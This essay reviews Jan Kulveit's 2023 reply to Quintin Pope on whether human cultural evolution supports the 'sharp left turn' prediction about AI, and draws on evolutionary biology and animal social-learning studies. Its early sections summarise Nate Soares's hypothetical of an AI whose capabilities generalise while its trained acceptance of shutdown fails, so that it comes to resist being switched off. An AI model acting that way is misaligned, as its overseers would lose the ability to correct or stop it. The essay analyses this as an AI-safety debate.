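# Jan Kulveit's "We don't understand what happened with culture enough": human culture and the sharp left turn

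## The argument Kulveit was answering

"We don't understand what happened with culture enough" is a short essay by Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Kulveit posted it on 9 October 2023 to LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. It answers "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn", an April 2023 essay in which another alignment researcher, Quintin Pope, argued that the human jump in ability had a known cause, culture, with no counterpart in AI training. Kulveit argues that nobody understands what culture did for our ancestors well enough to dismiss the comparison between human evolution and AI on those grounds. He claims only that Pope's reason for dismissing it fails, not that human evolution shows a sudden jump in AI is coming.

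Kulveit wrote his reply because he thought Pope's essay was misleading about evolutionary history and a prize had made it too visible to leave unanswered. The prize came from a contest that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation with a large programme on AI risk, opened in March 2023 for work that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reported on 29 September that the contest had drawn 135 submissions and that Pope's essay had won one of the two first prizes of $50,000. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and they sometimes liked an entry for arguing crisply towards a conclusion they rejected. Kulveit had already objected in the comments under Pope's essay, and he wrote the longer reply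 ten days after the announcement.

### The sharp left turn

Kulveit was answering a prediction by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In June 2022, Soares wrote that some team would eventually build an AI that performs well far outside the situations it met in training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology and so threaten the whole world. He predicted that its earlier good behaviour would prove shallow and would not carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn". *Sharp Left Turn*, LessWrong's index page for the topic, similarly defines it as capabilities generalizing across many domains while the alignment that held earlier does not.

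Soares illustrates the argument with an invented company. Its engineers train an AI in video games and simulations, teach it to let operators remove it from a game, and find that it answers moral questions as well as any others. They conclude that alignment is easy. When the sharp left turn comes, the training that taught the system to reason without fooling itself keeps working in new settings, but the training that taught it to accept shutdown does not. The system now plans well enough to recognize that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals.

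Soares argues that training in competence should last and training in goals should not, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Almost any sufficiently strong training therefore pushes a system towards general competence, but no comparable force pushes its goals towards those of its developers. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the point in terms of feedback, in a 2022 passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. A wrong belief produces wrong predictions, and the errors correct it. A goal that agrees with the training signal on every case the developers test, but departs from it elsewhere, gets no such correction.

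The main support for this argument is the evolution analogy, which compares natural selection producing humans to a training process producing AI. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in getting copies of its genes into later generations through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. Ancestral apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, without thinking about genetic fitness, and in their surroundings both habits spread their genes. Their descendants became capable of general reasoning and reached the Moon, although natural selection had never favoured skill at building rockets. People could have used the same reasoning to work out how to maximize their genetic fitness, but they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

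The analogy therefore supports two claims, that capability jumped and that alignment with what natural selection favored did not follow. Kulveit and Pope mostly argue about the jump. Soares supports the claim of a jump with measurable quantities. Humans with machines far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo carried, and the curves for these bend sharply once humans appear. He says explicitly that he does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

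But Soares's measures, such as airspeed, cannot separate what a better brain contributed from what accumulated knowledge did. Aircraft arrived hundreds of thousands of years after *Homo sapiens*, and people learned a great deal in that time. Among the replies Soares expected were that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, that humans were perhaps not so far above the trend, and that the human advantage was "simply the invention of culture". He chose not to argue the matter further there. His version of the culture reply also includes the claim that nothing growing up inside our existing culture could overtake us. Pope's essay uses culture differently and more carefully.

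### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope starts from two learning processes, one nested in the other. Natural selection is the outer optimizer, which changes genes a little in each generation. It has produced brains, and each brain is an inner optimizer that learns from birth to death. Pope then compares what happens to this within-lifetime learning in other animals and in humans.

In an ordinary animal species, on his account, a generation is born and its members learn throughout their lives, taking many billions of learning steps between them. Then they die and all of it is lost. What remains is a slight shift in the species' genes, owing to some animals having left more offspring than others. The next generation begins again from nearly the same place. However much the brains learn, the species can advance only as fast as its genes change, a limit known as the genetic bottleneck.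 (Kulveit thinks this description of animals is wrong.)

The human cycle differs at one step, because each generation passes some of what it has learned to the next through culture before it dies. Pope likens this to knowledge distillation, a machine-learning technique in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Children have brains much like their ancestors' but learn from better data, and they can pass on what they add.

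He then estimates how much faster this makes things. Suppose that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

2 × 31.6 million × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per person per generation.

Selection, in the same period, takes one step. Suppose next that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture:

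1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000.

Pope rounds this and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Pope's arithmetic is correct, but it counts steps, so it gives a ratio of speeds only if the steps are comparable in size. One update in one brain has to be worth at least as much as a generation of selection acting on a population. Pope thinks the brain is probably the stronger optimizer step for step, but he gives no measurement. If an update were worth a thousandth of a generation's selection, the advantage would drop from 126,000 to 126, and at about one part in 126,000 it would vanish. He also assumes that one part in 10,000 survives, a figure he picked to be conservative. The surviving part must also be new. If a child learns from her mother to crack nuts exactly as her grandmother did, she has received information, but the culture has not advanced.

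Because the estimated factor is 100,000, only large errors would overturn the conclusion that culture can move faster than genes. The estimate is much less help with Kulveit's question of what started the accumulation of culture and why it started in one lineage. It only gives a speed for culture once accumulation is under way.

Pope argues that the change looked sudden because a huge resource had been going to waste. In his account, ancestral brains improved smoothly as they grew larger or more efficient, but for a long time this made little difference because what each individual learned was lost at death. When culture began to preserve some of that learning, the learning capacity that selection had already built suddenly mattered. A stock of unused resources that allows fast progress once something unlocks it is called an overhang. His explanation doesn't require individual brains to have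 suddenly become more general, and it implies that the jump could happen only once, because little waste remained afterward.

Two other writers have restated this argument, emphasizing different parts of it. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, published four days before Kulveit's essay, stresses that Pope thinks the human case supports neither side, because we know why the jump occurred. Byrnes reads Pope as arguing that humans pass on ideas at a far higher bandwidth than other animals, and that language models resemble humans in this respect. Byrnes objects that for knowledge to grow, somebody must also pick out the good ideas and build on them without limit. An AI that already had the bandwidth might therefore still jump if it acquired those abilities.

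### Why Pope expects no such release in AI

If a billionfold waste caused the human jump, AI developers would need to be wasting learning on a similar scale for another jump to happen. Pope finds no such waste in the AI training of early 2023. To copy evolution, a developer would have to start vast numbers of separate learners from scratch, let each take billions of steps, make one small adjustment to the design and then delete them all. Developers instead put most of their computing power into a single large model. They follow scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how performance improves with computing power, model size and data. OpenAI, for instance, settled much of GPT-4's training process on small models first, and predicted some aspects of its performance from models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the computing power used to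 tune GPT-4 even equalled that used in the final training run.

He concedes that AI development resembles evolution in one way: developers train each new model from scratch and so throw away the computing that went into the last one. But each leading model uses several times more computing than its predecessor, which limits what there is to recover. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering that would help a little, but far less than the change from genes to culture did.

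Researchers have also tried nested learning on purpose, and Pope takes the results as further evidence. One well-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used between 10 and 40 times more computing on its inner loop than on its outer one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

Pope concludes that to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, a developer would have to create an inner optimizer whose training objective did not mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this absurd even for someone who cares only about capability. A commenter on the essay replied that the description fits the AI industry as a whole, because many companies start fresh training runs, some with little thought for safety, and the outer process is just the slow copying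 of whatever did best. This reply identifies a nested structure that Pope leaves out because he looks only at single companies. It does not by itself show that the industry discards learning on a billionfold scale, since methods and data do carry forward from one model to the next.

Pope answers the other half of the analogy, about condoms, more briefly. He argues that people alive today were never trained in the ancestral environment, because each brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. On this view, ancient and modern humans are the products of two training runs on different data, so the difference in their behavior doesn't show what one trained AI will do when its circumstances change. People who use the condom example tend instead to treat humans as a single system that was trained in the ancestral environment and misbehaved when released into the modern one. Kulveit barely addresses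 this half of the essay.

### The conditional

Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars sometimes explode because it fits landmines where the hubcaps should go. Other car makers can leave out the landmines, and the explosions give them no reason to suspect that cars in general tend to explode.

The comparison illustrates a conditional that Pope singles out as extremely important:

- IF we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sharp left turn,
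- AND that mechanism does not apply to AI development,
- THEN there is no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop.

Kulveit thinks evolution should not be used even to illustrate how a jump might happen. He does not rule out fast progress in AI and names two ways it could happen, but he wants people to judge them on evidence from AI.

The conditional is sound, or nearly so. Someone who knows exactly why one car exploded, and knows that another car lacks the part responsible, learns nothing about the second car from the first. But the first condition is demanding, because it requires knowing the actual cause and not just a plausible one. If some other process produced the human jump, or was an essential part of it, AI training could lack Pope's mechanism and still have the real one. Pope's survey of AI training looks only for learning that is lost because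 there is no way to pass it on, so it is reassuring only to the extent that this is the right thing to look for.

Kulveit disputes the first condition, arguing that we do not understand the mechanism. He also doubts the second, but his essay depends mainly on the first objection. If he is right, Pope's conclusion does not follow, and neither does its opposite. The human case would again be evidence of uncertain weight that might bear on AI, and Soares's prediction would still need its own argument.

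## Kulveit's case: culture as a new search process

Kulveit places Pope's reading of evolutionary history somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". His essay is quick and loosely ordered. Rearranged, its argument has five premises:

1. Animals have many transmission channels besides genes. If merely passing on more of what brains learn had brought a huge gain, some lineage would probably have taken it long before humans did.
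2. Monkeys have a high-capacity channel for imitation, their mirror neurons, and no explosion of ability followed.
3. A different event may have come first. Practices began to spread from person to person on their own, and this started a second evolutionary search beside the genetic one.
4. The traits of people alive today cannot show what started culture, because human genes have been adapting to life with culture for about ten thousand generations.
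5. Some of the possible starting events would have produced a jump even among animals with plenty of channel capacity.

All five bear on the first condition of Pope's conditional.

### Channels other than genes

Pope wrote that animals can pass information to the next generation only through changes in their genes. Taken literally, this is false, and Kulveit lists exceptions. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers pass on symbionts, the microbes that live in or on a body. Conditions before birth and hormonal, chemical and bio-electric signals alter how offspring develop. Epigenetic marks, which change how strongly a gene is expressed without changing the gene, can pass from parent to offspring. Beavers leave dams that shape the lives of later beavers. The biologists Russell Bonduriansky and Troy Day, interviewed in Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *Extended Heredity*,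 say that evidence never settled the old dispute in favour of purely genetic heredity, and that a growing number of studies now count against it.

Kulveit also infers from the list that transmission is probably not a hard problem for natural selection, because many lineages have evolved solutions to it. Animals would then have increased their use of these channels until the benefit of a little more transmission no longer outweighed the time, energy and brain tissue it required. Pope's explanation requires an enormous gain from further transmission to have remained unused, which Kulveit finds surprising.

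But most of the channels on the list carry nothing that a brain has learned. If a mother's hormones could prepare her young for any of 16 kinds of season, they would convey four bits. A dam provides young beavers with a pond, but not with instructions for building a dam. Only imitation and teaching clearly pass on learned behaviour, so the argument about an untouched gain depends on them.

A thought experiment from the comments under Pope's essay helps Kulveit's case. The commenter guessed that if meerkats could pass everything they knew to their young, they would still live like ordinary meerkats, perhaps 30% more successfully. If so, animals passed on little because they had little worth passing on, and the ability to pass on more would not have changed much.

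Another reader objected that culture may need generations of effort before it becomes beneficial, and selection doesn't favour traits that are harmful now but useful later. A large gain could therefore have stayed out of reach even though smaller versions of the same ability evolved many times. This would support Pope's claim that a large gain was left untouched, but he would then need to explain how one lineage got through the generations before culture became beneficial.

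### The mirror-neuron argument

A mirror neuron is a brain cell that fires both when an animal performs an action, such as grasping food, and when it watches another animal perform it. Neuroscientists found these cells in macaque monkeys in 1992. Kulveit quotes a figure that they make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, the inferior frontal and inferior parietal cortex. He regards this as a massive amount of computing power and compares the process to behavioural cloning, in which engineers train a machine to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. On this reading, a young monkey could quickly pick up its parent's way of moving just by watching. Kulveit invites readers to estimate how much information could be passed on this way but gives no estimate himself.

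The argument assumes that evolution produced mirror neurons as a device for copying. Cook, Bird, Catmur and colleagues (2014) dispute this in *Mirror neurons: From origin to function*. On their account, an infant begins with visual neurons that respond to the sight of movements and motor neurons that produce them, but the matching pairs are not yet reliably linked. When the infant pushes out its lips and an adult does the same, the motor neurons for the movement and the visual neurons for the sight of it are active together. If one event regularly predicts the other, the connection strengthens until the sight alone makes the motor neurons fire. This is associative learning, the process by which a dog comes to salivate at a signal for food. A wide range of animals can learn this way, including invertebrates.

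Several findings fit this account. Some macaque mirror neurons respond more to pliers gripping an object, or to the sound of crumpling plastic, than to the same action done by hand, although ancestral monkeys never encountered either. In people, short training can reverse the mirror effect. Catmur and her colleagues had volunteers move their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move, and vice versa, for about 90 minutes. Before the training, watching an index finger move activated the volunteers' own index-finger muscle more than watching a little finger did. Afterwards, the pattern was reversed. Cecilia Heyes, another co-author of the 2014 paper, told BrainFacts in *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* that mirror neurons are very easy to make.

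If she and her colleagues are right, selection supplied a general ability to learn, and mirror neurons are one by-product of that ability. This would also limit what mirror neurons could transmit. If a neuron acquires its matching property because the monkey has both seen and made a movement, it cannot explain how the monkey first learned to make that movement. It might still help the monkey learn a new sequence of familiar movements, and many skills are such sequences.

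Others give genes a larger role. Behme (2014) replies in *The role of mirror neurons in language acquisition and evolution* that genes may specify how neurons learn without specifying what they learn. An evolved readiness to form mirror neurons would preserve part of Kulveit's claim. Bertenthal (2014) adds in *The insufficiency of associative learning for explaining development* that animals learn some associations far more easily than others. Rats connect illness with the smell of a food but not with sights or sounds, and 18-month-old children copied an adult pulling a barbell apart but not a mechanical pincer doing the same. Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed the later research in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* and found that it supported general associative learning. However, both had co-written the 2014 paper that Behme and Bertenthal were answering, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive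 Science still treats the role of genetic predispositions as debated.

A bigger problem for Kulveit's case is that macaques copy very little. Taylor, writing on a Harvard science site, notes that adult macaques have mirror neurons but do not mimic. One experiment found that newborn macaques copied mouth movements at three days old, but not at one, seven or fourteen days. Some other monkeys do imitate, contrary to an older view. Cook and colleagues cite experiments showing imitation in marmosets, budgerigars and dogs, but marmosets are only distantly related to macaques. The link between mirror neurons and copying is better established in humans. Heyes and Catmur report strong evidence from brain damage, brain stimulation and imaging that the regions containing these cells help people copy the form of a body movement.

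Macaques thus have the cells but barely use them for imitation, which fits both sides of the dispute. Kulveit can say that the capacity was there but copying more was not worth the trouble, while Pope can say that the cells could never transmit much, so the bottleneck was real. The share of neurons involved cannot settle this, because a channel's capacity depends on how many different actions a watcher can pick up in a given time and how accurately it can reproduce them, neither of which Kulveit measures.

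Kulveit's case survives without mirror neurons, but it is weaker. Some animals learn from their parents, whichever cells are responsible, so what an animal learned was not always lost when it died. But mirror neurons were his only evidence that animals could pass on much information this way. His remaining premises do not depend on that claim.

### Practices that spread on their own

Kulveit's alternative begins with cultural replicators: practices, ideas or phrases that people copy from one another. Whether one of them spreads depends on R, the average number of new copies that each existing copy gives rise to. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for viruses. Suppose that 100 people know a way of knotting cord, and that in each round every carrier passes it to R others on average and then drops out. After 50 rounds the number of carriers is

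100 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 if R is 0.9, and

100 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 11,700 if R is 1.1.

A small difference in how well people copy or how often they meet determines whether the knot dies out or reaches everybody. A gradual change in brains or group size could therefore have had an abrupt effect once it raised R above 1.

The resulting growth need not be fast in years. With R at 1.01, the 100 carriers become only about 164 after 50 rounds and about two million after 1,000. If each round lasts a 20-year generation, 1,000 rounds take 20,000 years. That is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed, but nobody living through it would have noticed a jump.

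Kulveit believes that crossing this threshold may have been the most important event since life began. Genes were the first replicators to support open-ended evolutionary search, and cultural replicators were the second. He describes culture as a "multi-brain parallel immortal evolutionary search computation". Many people try variations at once, others copy the ones that work or appeal to them, and the process continues when any one person dies. It is also faster than genetic evolution, since someone can change a recipe in an afternoon, while a genetic change requires a new generation.

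Kulveit argues that people found several large advantages through this search. Fire let them spend far less energy on digestion. Symbolic communication compressed their knowledge into a form that survives repeated copying. Specialization and trade let groups achieve what no member could alone. Even ants, with their tiny brains, benefit greatly from easy coordination.

Pope also gives culture the leading part, but the two accounts differ on which resources were unused and on what came first. For Pope, the unused resource was what brains learned and then lost, and people used it by passing more of it on. For Kulveit, the resources were largely outside the brain, such as firewood or cooperation with strangers, and people reached them through a new kind of search. Once there was more worth knowing, children who could absorb more had an advantage, so selection increased how much each generation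 could learn from the last. High transmission would then be as much a result of the human jump as its cause.

Kulveit does not explain what made our ancestors begin this search. A search requires people to produce variations, keep the better ones and build on them, and an R above 1 does not ensure that they will. A practice can have an R above 1 and be useless, as many fashions are. If every mother in a stable animal population teaches her surviving young to hunt, R is already about 1, but this need not lead to anything more. Fire is also an awkward example, because archaeologists have found traces of its use that are about a million years old. If cultural evolution led to the use of fire, it was under way long before *Homo sapiens* and produced little else of note for hundreds of thousands of years.

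Kulveit says he is not a specialist in human evolution, and he does not insist on this account. In his April comment under Pope's essay, he had named several others. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that people gained by predicting and manipulating one another, so the problem grew harder as brains improved, and selection kept favouring larger brains. A related hypothesis is that large, complicated social groups drove the growth in brain size. A third, self-domestication, is that humans selected one another for friendliness and low aggression, as they later did with dogs, and so became able to act in large groups. He allowed that the truth might be a combination of these, or something stranger. Kulveit needs only one serious rival to Pope's explanation to undermine Pope's first condition, and he does not have to show which is true.

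### Wolves and chihuahuas

To choose between these accounts, readers of Pope's essay compared humans with their nearest relatives. One cited tests in which four-year-old children did about as well as young chimpanzees on most tasks, but far better on those they could solve by copying somebody. This might suggest that our ancestors advanced rapidly because they were unusually good at learning from others.

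Kulveit gives this inference very little weight. Chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, but they became so after people began living with their ancestors and breeding them. Their loyalty today doesn't show that unusual loyalty started domestication. In the same way, once human groups had skills worth learning, parents who taught them well and children who learned them quickly would have left more descendants. About ten thousand generations of this would give today's children an extraordinary talent for imitation, whether or not that talent had started human culture.

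In the documented case of adult milk-drinking, culture also changed before genes did. Most adult mammals cannot digest the sugar in milk, but many humans can because the genes for it spread among peoples who already kept herds. Someone who saw only the modern herders might think the ability came first and caused the herding.

The comparison also counts against Kulveit's own candidates. We can't infer from our gift for language that language began the process, or from our tolerance of strangers that self-domestication did. He can accept this, since he is arguing that we don't know what happened. But the chihuahua point only covers evidence from the traits of living people. Researchers can also work out which changes came first from stone tools, fossils and ancient DNA, which date from before most of those generations had passed.

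### A spell of 128 bits

For his last argument, Kulveit imagines a fantasy world in which a human ancestor who exactly repeats a certain 128-bit string, the first cultural replicator, can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The string is as long as 16 characters of ordinary computer text, and an animal able to learn a short birdsong could probably store and pass on that much. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a population might go millions of years without finding the right one.

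Once somebody did, the string would spread quickly. If carriers taught it to all their children and to nobody else, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would grow by half each generation. Starting from one person in 10,000, carriers would make up half the population after about 23 generations, or about 460 years.

Channel capacity does not explain the jump in this world. An observer who measured how much each generation passed to the next would find ample spare capacity and no waste on the scale Pope describes, and would wrongly conclude that no jump was possible. Widening the channel tenfold would not have helped either, because the population lacked one particular thing to send.

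The example depends on partial success bringing no reward, so an ancestor who gets 127 of the 128 bits right gains nothing. Many real skills do reward partial success. A crude hand-axe is better than none, and a slightly better one is better still, so people can improve it step by step without a sudden jump. Kulveit says that we do not know whether history was like stumbling on a string, as in the example, or on a piece of code, a ratchet (a change that holds once made and makes the next one possible) or something else, so we cannot rule out a comparison that suggests discontinuities.

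This is enough to refute Pope's claim as worded, because Pope said that there was no reason to refer to evolution at all. How much it should change a forecast depends on how likely a cause resembling the spell is to be right. Pope's dismissal is badly mistaken if the chance is one in three, but if it is one in a thousand, the dismissal is nearly right in practice, though still wrong in principle. Kulveit doesn't estimate this probability, and it can't be derived from his thought experiment.

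Kulveit thinks that because nobody understands the human case, applying it to AI mostly carries over that lack of understanding. He still leans towards a discontinuity if something like the start of culture could happen among AI systems, because cultural evolution led people to several large resources in a relatively short time.

### Where Kulveit agrees with Pope

Like Pope, Kulveit is skeptical of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution, including those about sudden jumps. He also accepts part of the framework that Pope and Soares both use, and thinks genetic evolution and brains fit the roles of outer and inner optimizer reasonably well. But he observes that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except humans. One reader disputed this exception, arguing that humans have been extremely successful at copying their genes because there are about 8 billion humans and at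 most 300,000 chimpanzees. Others answered that the gene is the unit of selection, so a species' total population is the wrong measure.

Kulveit considers the relation between brains and culture very unlike that between an outer and an inner optimizer. He does not explain why, but one difference is that an outer optimizer produces many inner ones and keeps those that score well on some objective, whereas no brain produces and selects cultures this way. Another is that a culture is spread over many brains, outlasts them all, and trains each new one from infancy. If culture was the source of the human jump, the jump came from something that arose between learners, not from a single learner that suddenly outgrew the process that made it, which is how Soares pictures the danger from AI. Neither Soares's invented company nor Pope, in his survey of training runs, was looking at what arises between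 learners.

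## Pope's answer and the evidence on how culture took off

Pope answered Kulveit's essay, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, with one comment below it. He did not want to spend more time on the argument, so he pasted in two earlier replies, one from the comments on his own essay and one he had posted on Twitter after the prize announcement. Kulveit responded to both in the same discussion. They disagreed about why animals never accumulated knowledge as people do, a question that biologists and archaeologists have studied using experiments, models and stone tools.

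### Full channels or costly lessons

Pope concedes that animals pass on information through channels besides genes, but he thinks these channels already carry about as much as they can. Each generation therefore gets about the same head start over animals that inherit only genes. Pope graphs this as a line for all information that stays a nearly constant distance above the line for genetic information. In humans, he says, culture can carry ever more information, so the gap keeps widening. The speed of within-lifetime learning affects how fast a species advances only when culture can grow in this way.

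This argument is better than the one in Pope's essay because it doesn't assume that animals lose everything they learn. But it assumes that their channels for passing on knowledge are full, which Kulveit denies. He thinks the effort of passing on knowledge holds animals back, and that they could pass on more than they do, perhaps more than their young could absorb.

On either account, a chimpanzee community's culture would not grow. The accounts differ on what would happen if something new and valuable to learn appeared. If the channels were full, young chimpanzees could learn it only by learning less of something else. If the effort of learning was the limit, they would learn it once the reward justified that effort.

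### More data or new software

On Twitter, Kulveit had asked what remained of Pope's main point if animals had escaped the genetic bottleneck many times and only one species had taken off. He argued that humans had apparently crossed some threshold, and that Pope had explained neither its cause nor its size. Pope answered that humans are a massive outlier in how much cultural information they transmit, and that he had never set out to explain why humans in particular became one. He wanted to describe the jump in the terms that matter for AI, namely the amount and quality of data and the computing power applied to it.

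Kulveit thinks the main question is what type of thing culture is. Pope treats it as more data, but it might be closer to new software. Old telephone wires can carry far more information than a voice call uses, so adding a modem at each end greatly increases the usable capacity of the same wire. Symbolic language could have done something similar by making every existing channel more efficient and letting many brains work on a problem together, as when hunters coordinate.

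Jacob Cannell, another participant in the discussion, had already argued for language, though he thought Kulveit was missing the point. He argued that civilization requires a critical level of transmission, where people pass on enough new knowledge to make up for what is lost when people die, and that none of the channels on Kulveit's list could carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Kulveit doubted that this was literally true, but said that if it were, it would prove his own point, because language is just the kind of innovation that can arrive suddenly.

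Pope supported the software comparison with a claim about apes. He wrote that people have taught several apes sign language, so their brains must be general enough for it. A wild group that acquired it, he argued, would plausibly keep it and benefit. The best-known test gives this only partial support. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, raised among people who signed to him. Nim learned about 125 signs, but when Terrace and his colleagues analysed more than 19,000 of his sign combinations in 1979, they found no good evidence of grammar. Nim often repeated what his teachers had just signed, and unlike a child's sentences, his combinations did not grow longer over time. Critics attributed the poor results to his bare classroom and the high turnover among his dozens of teachers.

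Bonobos have also learned to communicate with lexigrams, printed symbols that stand for words. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* lists this among the culture-like behaviours that require fairly sophisticated learning, such as imitation or teaching. So apes can learn symbols, perhaps from one another, but this is not enough to support Kulveit's comparison. If apes cannot combine symbols into an unlimited range of messages, language also required changes to the brain, which would have taken many generations.

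### Was an overhang necessary?

Pope also acknowledged in his Twitter reply that human progress may have depended on many things, such as a favourable environment, a habit of attending to others and not living entirely in water. He argued that an overhang was necessary but did not have to be sufficient, so AI will not repeat the human jump if it lacks a comparable overhang.

The inference is valid only if "overhang" means the same thing throughout. Kulveit asked whether the energy stored in wood would count as one, since people unlocked it when they mastered fire. He had been disputing the role of one specific resource, the learning that is lost when a brain dies and could be saved by passing more of it to offspring. If Pope means that resource, he and Kulveit disagree about whether it was necessary. If he means any unused resource, an overhang was almost certainly necessary, but Pope has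 not shown that AI lacks one, because he looked only for wasted computing. Kulveit complained that as Pope's position became more general, it became more likely to be true and harder to refute, but its implications for AI became less clear.

### How a smooth change could produce a kink

A simple model can show why the shape of human history does not settle the matter. It is only an illustration, and neither author proposed it. Let K be what a group knows, f the share of it that the next generation retains, and L the amount that each generation learns for itself. Then

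K in the next generation = f × K + L.

Growth stops when the amount lost, (1 − f) × K, equals L, so knowledge levels off at L ÷ (1 − f). That is 2L if f is 0.5, 10L if f is 0.9 and 100L if f is 0.99. This happens even though no channel is full, so Pope could be right that animals get a fixed head start but wrong that saturation is the reason.

Now suppose that knowledge also makes learning easier, as a sharp blade makes it easier to experiment with spears. If each unit of existing knowledge adds a further share a to what a generation learns, then

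K in the next generation = (f + a) × K + L.

The ceiling rises to L ÷ (1 − f − a), and once f + a reaches 1 there is no ceiling at all. Above 1, growth accelerates. For a group that starts with nothing, the totals after 500 generations, or 10,000 years at 20 years each, are:

| f + a | Knowledge after 500 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33L |
| 0.98 | 50L |
| 0.99 | 99L |
| 1.00 | 500L |
| 1.01 | about 14,400L |
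| 1.02 | about 998,000L |

Each row adds the same 0.01, so slightly better memory, larger groups or more patient parents could carry a population across the threshold without a sudden invention, and the record would still show a sharp kink. But if language had suddenly raised f + a from 0.9 to 1.02, the curve afterwards would look much the same. The kink therefore fits Pope's gradual improvement in transmission and Kulveit's new software equally well.

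In a 2012 simulation, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland similarly found that small changes in how faithfully individuals passed on information could start cumulative culture, while the rate at which they invented entirely new traits hardly mattered. This favours Pope's emphasis on transmission, and laboratory studies are also consistent with it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews experiments in which people pass paper airplanes, baskets or problem solutions along a chain. Improvements accumulated more readily when participants could teach or talk, and in larger or partially connected groups. However, improvements could also accumulate through selective copying of successful solutions alone, even when people did not understand why the solutions worked.

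The model leaves out a problem that Kulveit emphasizes, which is that a culture takes longer to learn as its knowledge grows. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* uses analytical models and simulations to explore how this limits accumulation. If the model included this effect, f would fall as K grew, and a ceiling would return. Specialization is one way around the problem, since nobody then has to learn everything. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Ben-Oren and colleagues showing that specialization can enlarge a population's repertoire of skills but leave it more vulnerable to a collapse in numbers.

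### What animals can learn from one another

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 come close to testing whether the channels are full or the lessons are demanding. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) installed a food box for two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed it in three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby.

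The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned the skill, all after seeing it succeed at least nine times, but another watched 406 successes without ever solving the task. The evidence for the first phase is incomplete because a theft destroyed the recordings of hundreds of attempts. But the researchers saw many of those attempts themselves, and the order in which chimpanzees learned matched who had watched whom.

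In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues found a similar ability in an insect. Their bees had to push a blue tab, which brought no reward, before they could push a red tab to reach sugar. Three colonies had access to the closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours each, and no bee reached the sugar. Even the demonstrators learned only after the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the sequence from a demonstrator. All five had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, while the five other bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes all failed. The successful bees may have copied a path by following closely, which demands less than imitation.

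These animals had the capacity to learn a skill they had never encountered in their ordinary lives. That is evidence against saturation in its strict form and for Kulveit's view that animals learn more when there is more worth learning. It does not show that they have the high-capacity channel he describes, because this was only one additional skill and most of the animals that watched did not learn it.

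The bumblebees are also an almost literal example of Pope's bottleneck. In temperate regions a colony usually lasts one generation, and the queens that survive it may have had little chance to learn from experienced workers. Bridges and colleagues note that this would erase any progress each year. They also suggest that wild bees rarely meet problems that would make such learning worthwhile. This is closer to Kulveit's explanation, and both explanations could be true of bumblebees.

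Other experiments have found limits that have little to do with channel capacity. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees practised a laborious way of getting a food token out of a box and then watched another chimpanzee use a better one. Only a small minority switched at first, but when the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those that had watched a knowledgeable chimpanzee changed over. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that chimpanzees failed outright to learn from demonstrations, though they had shown little interest in the materials. If animals can copy an improvement but usually don't bother, a larger channel would not help them much.

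### Why accumulation is rare

Kulveit found it surprising that evolution would leave a large gain from cultural transmission unused. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had offered an explanation in 1996. In their models, selection could maintain the ability to learn complex skills from others once it was common, but could not easily spread it while it was rare. The first animals with the ability bear its drawbacks and benefit little, because no others around them know anything complex enough to make it useful. A large gain could therefore remain unused for millions of years, as Pope's account requires.

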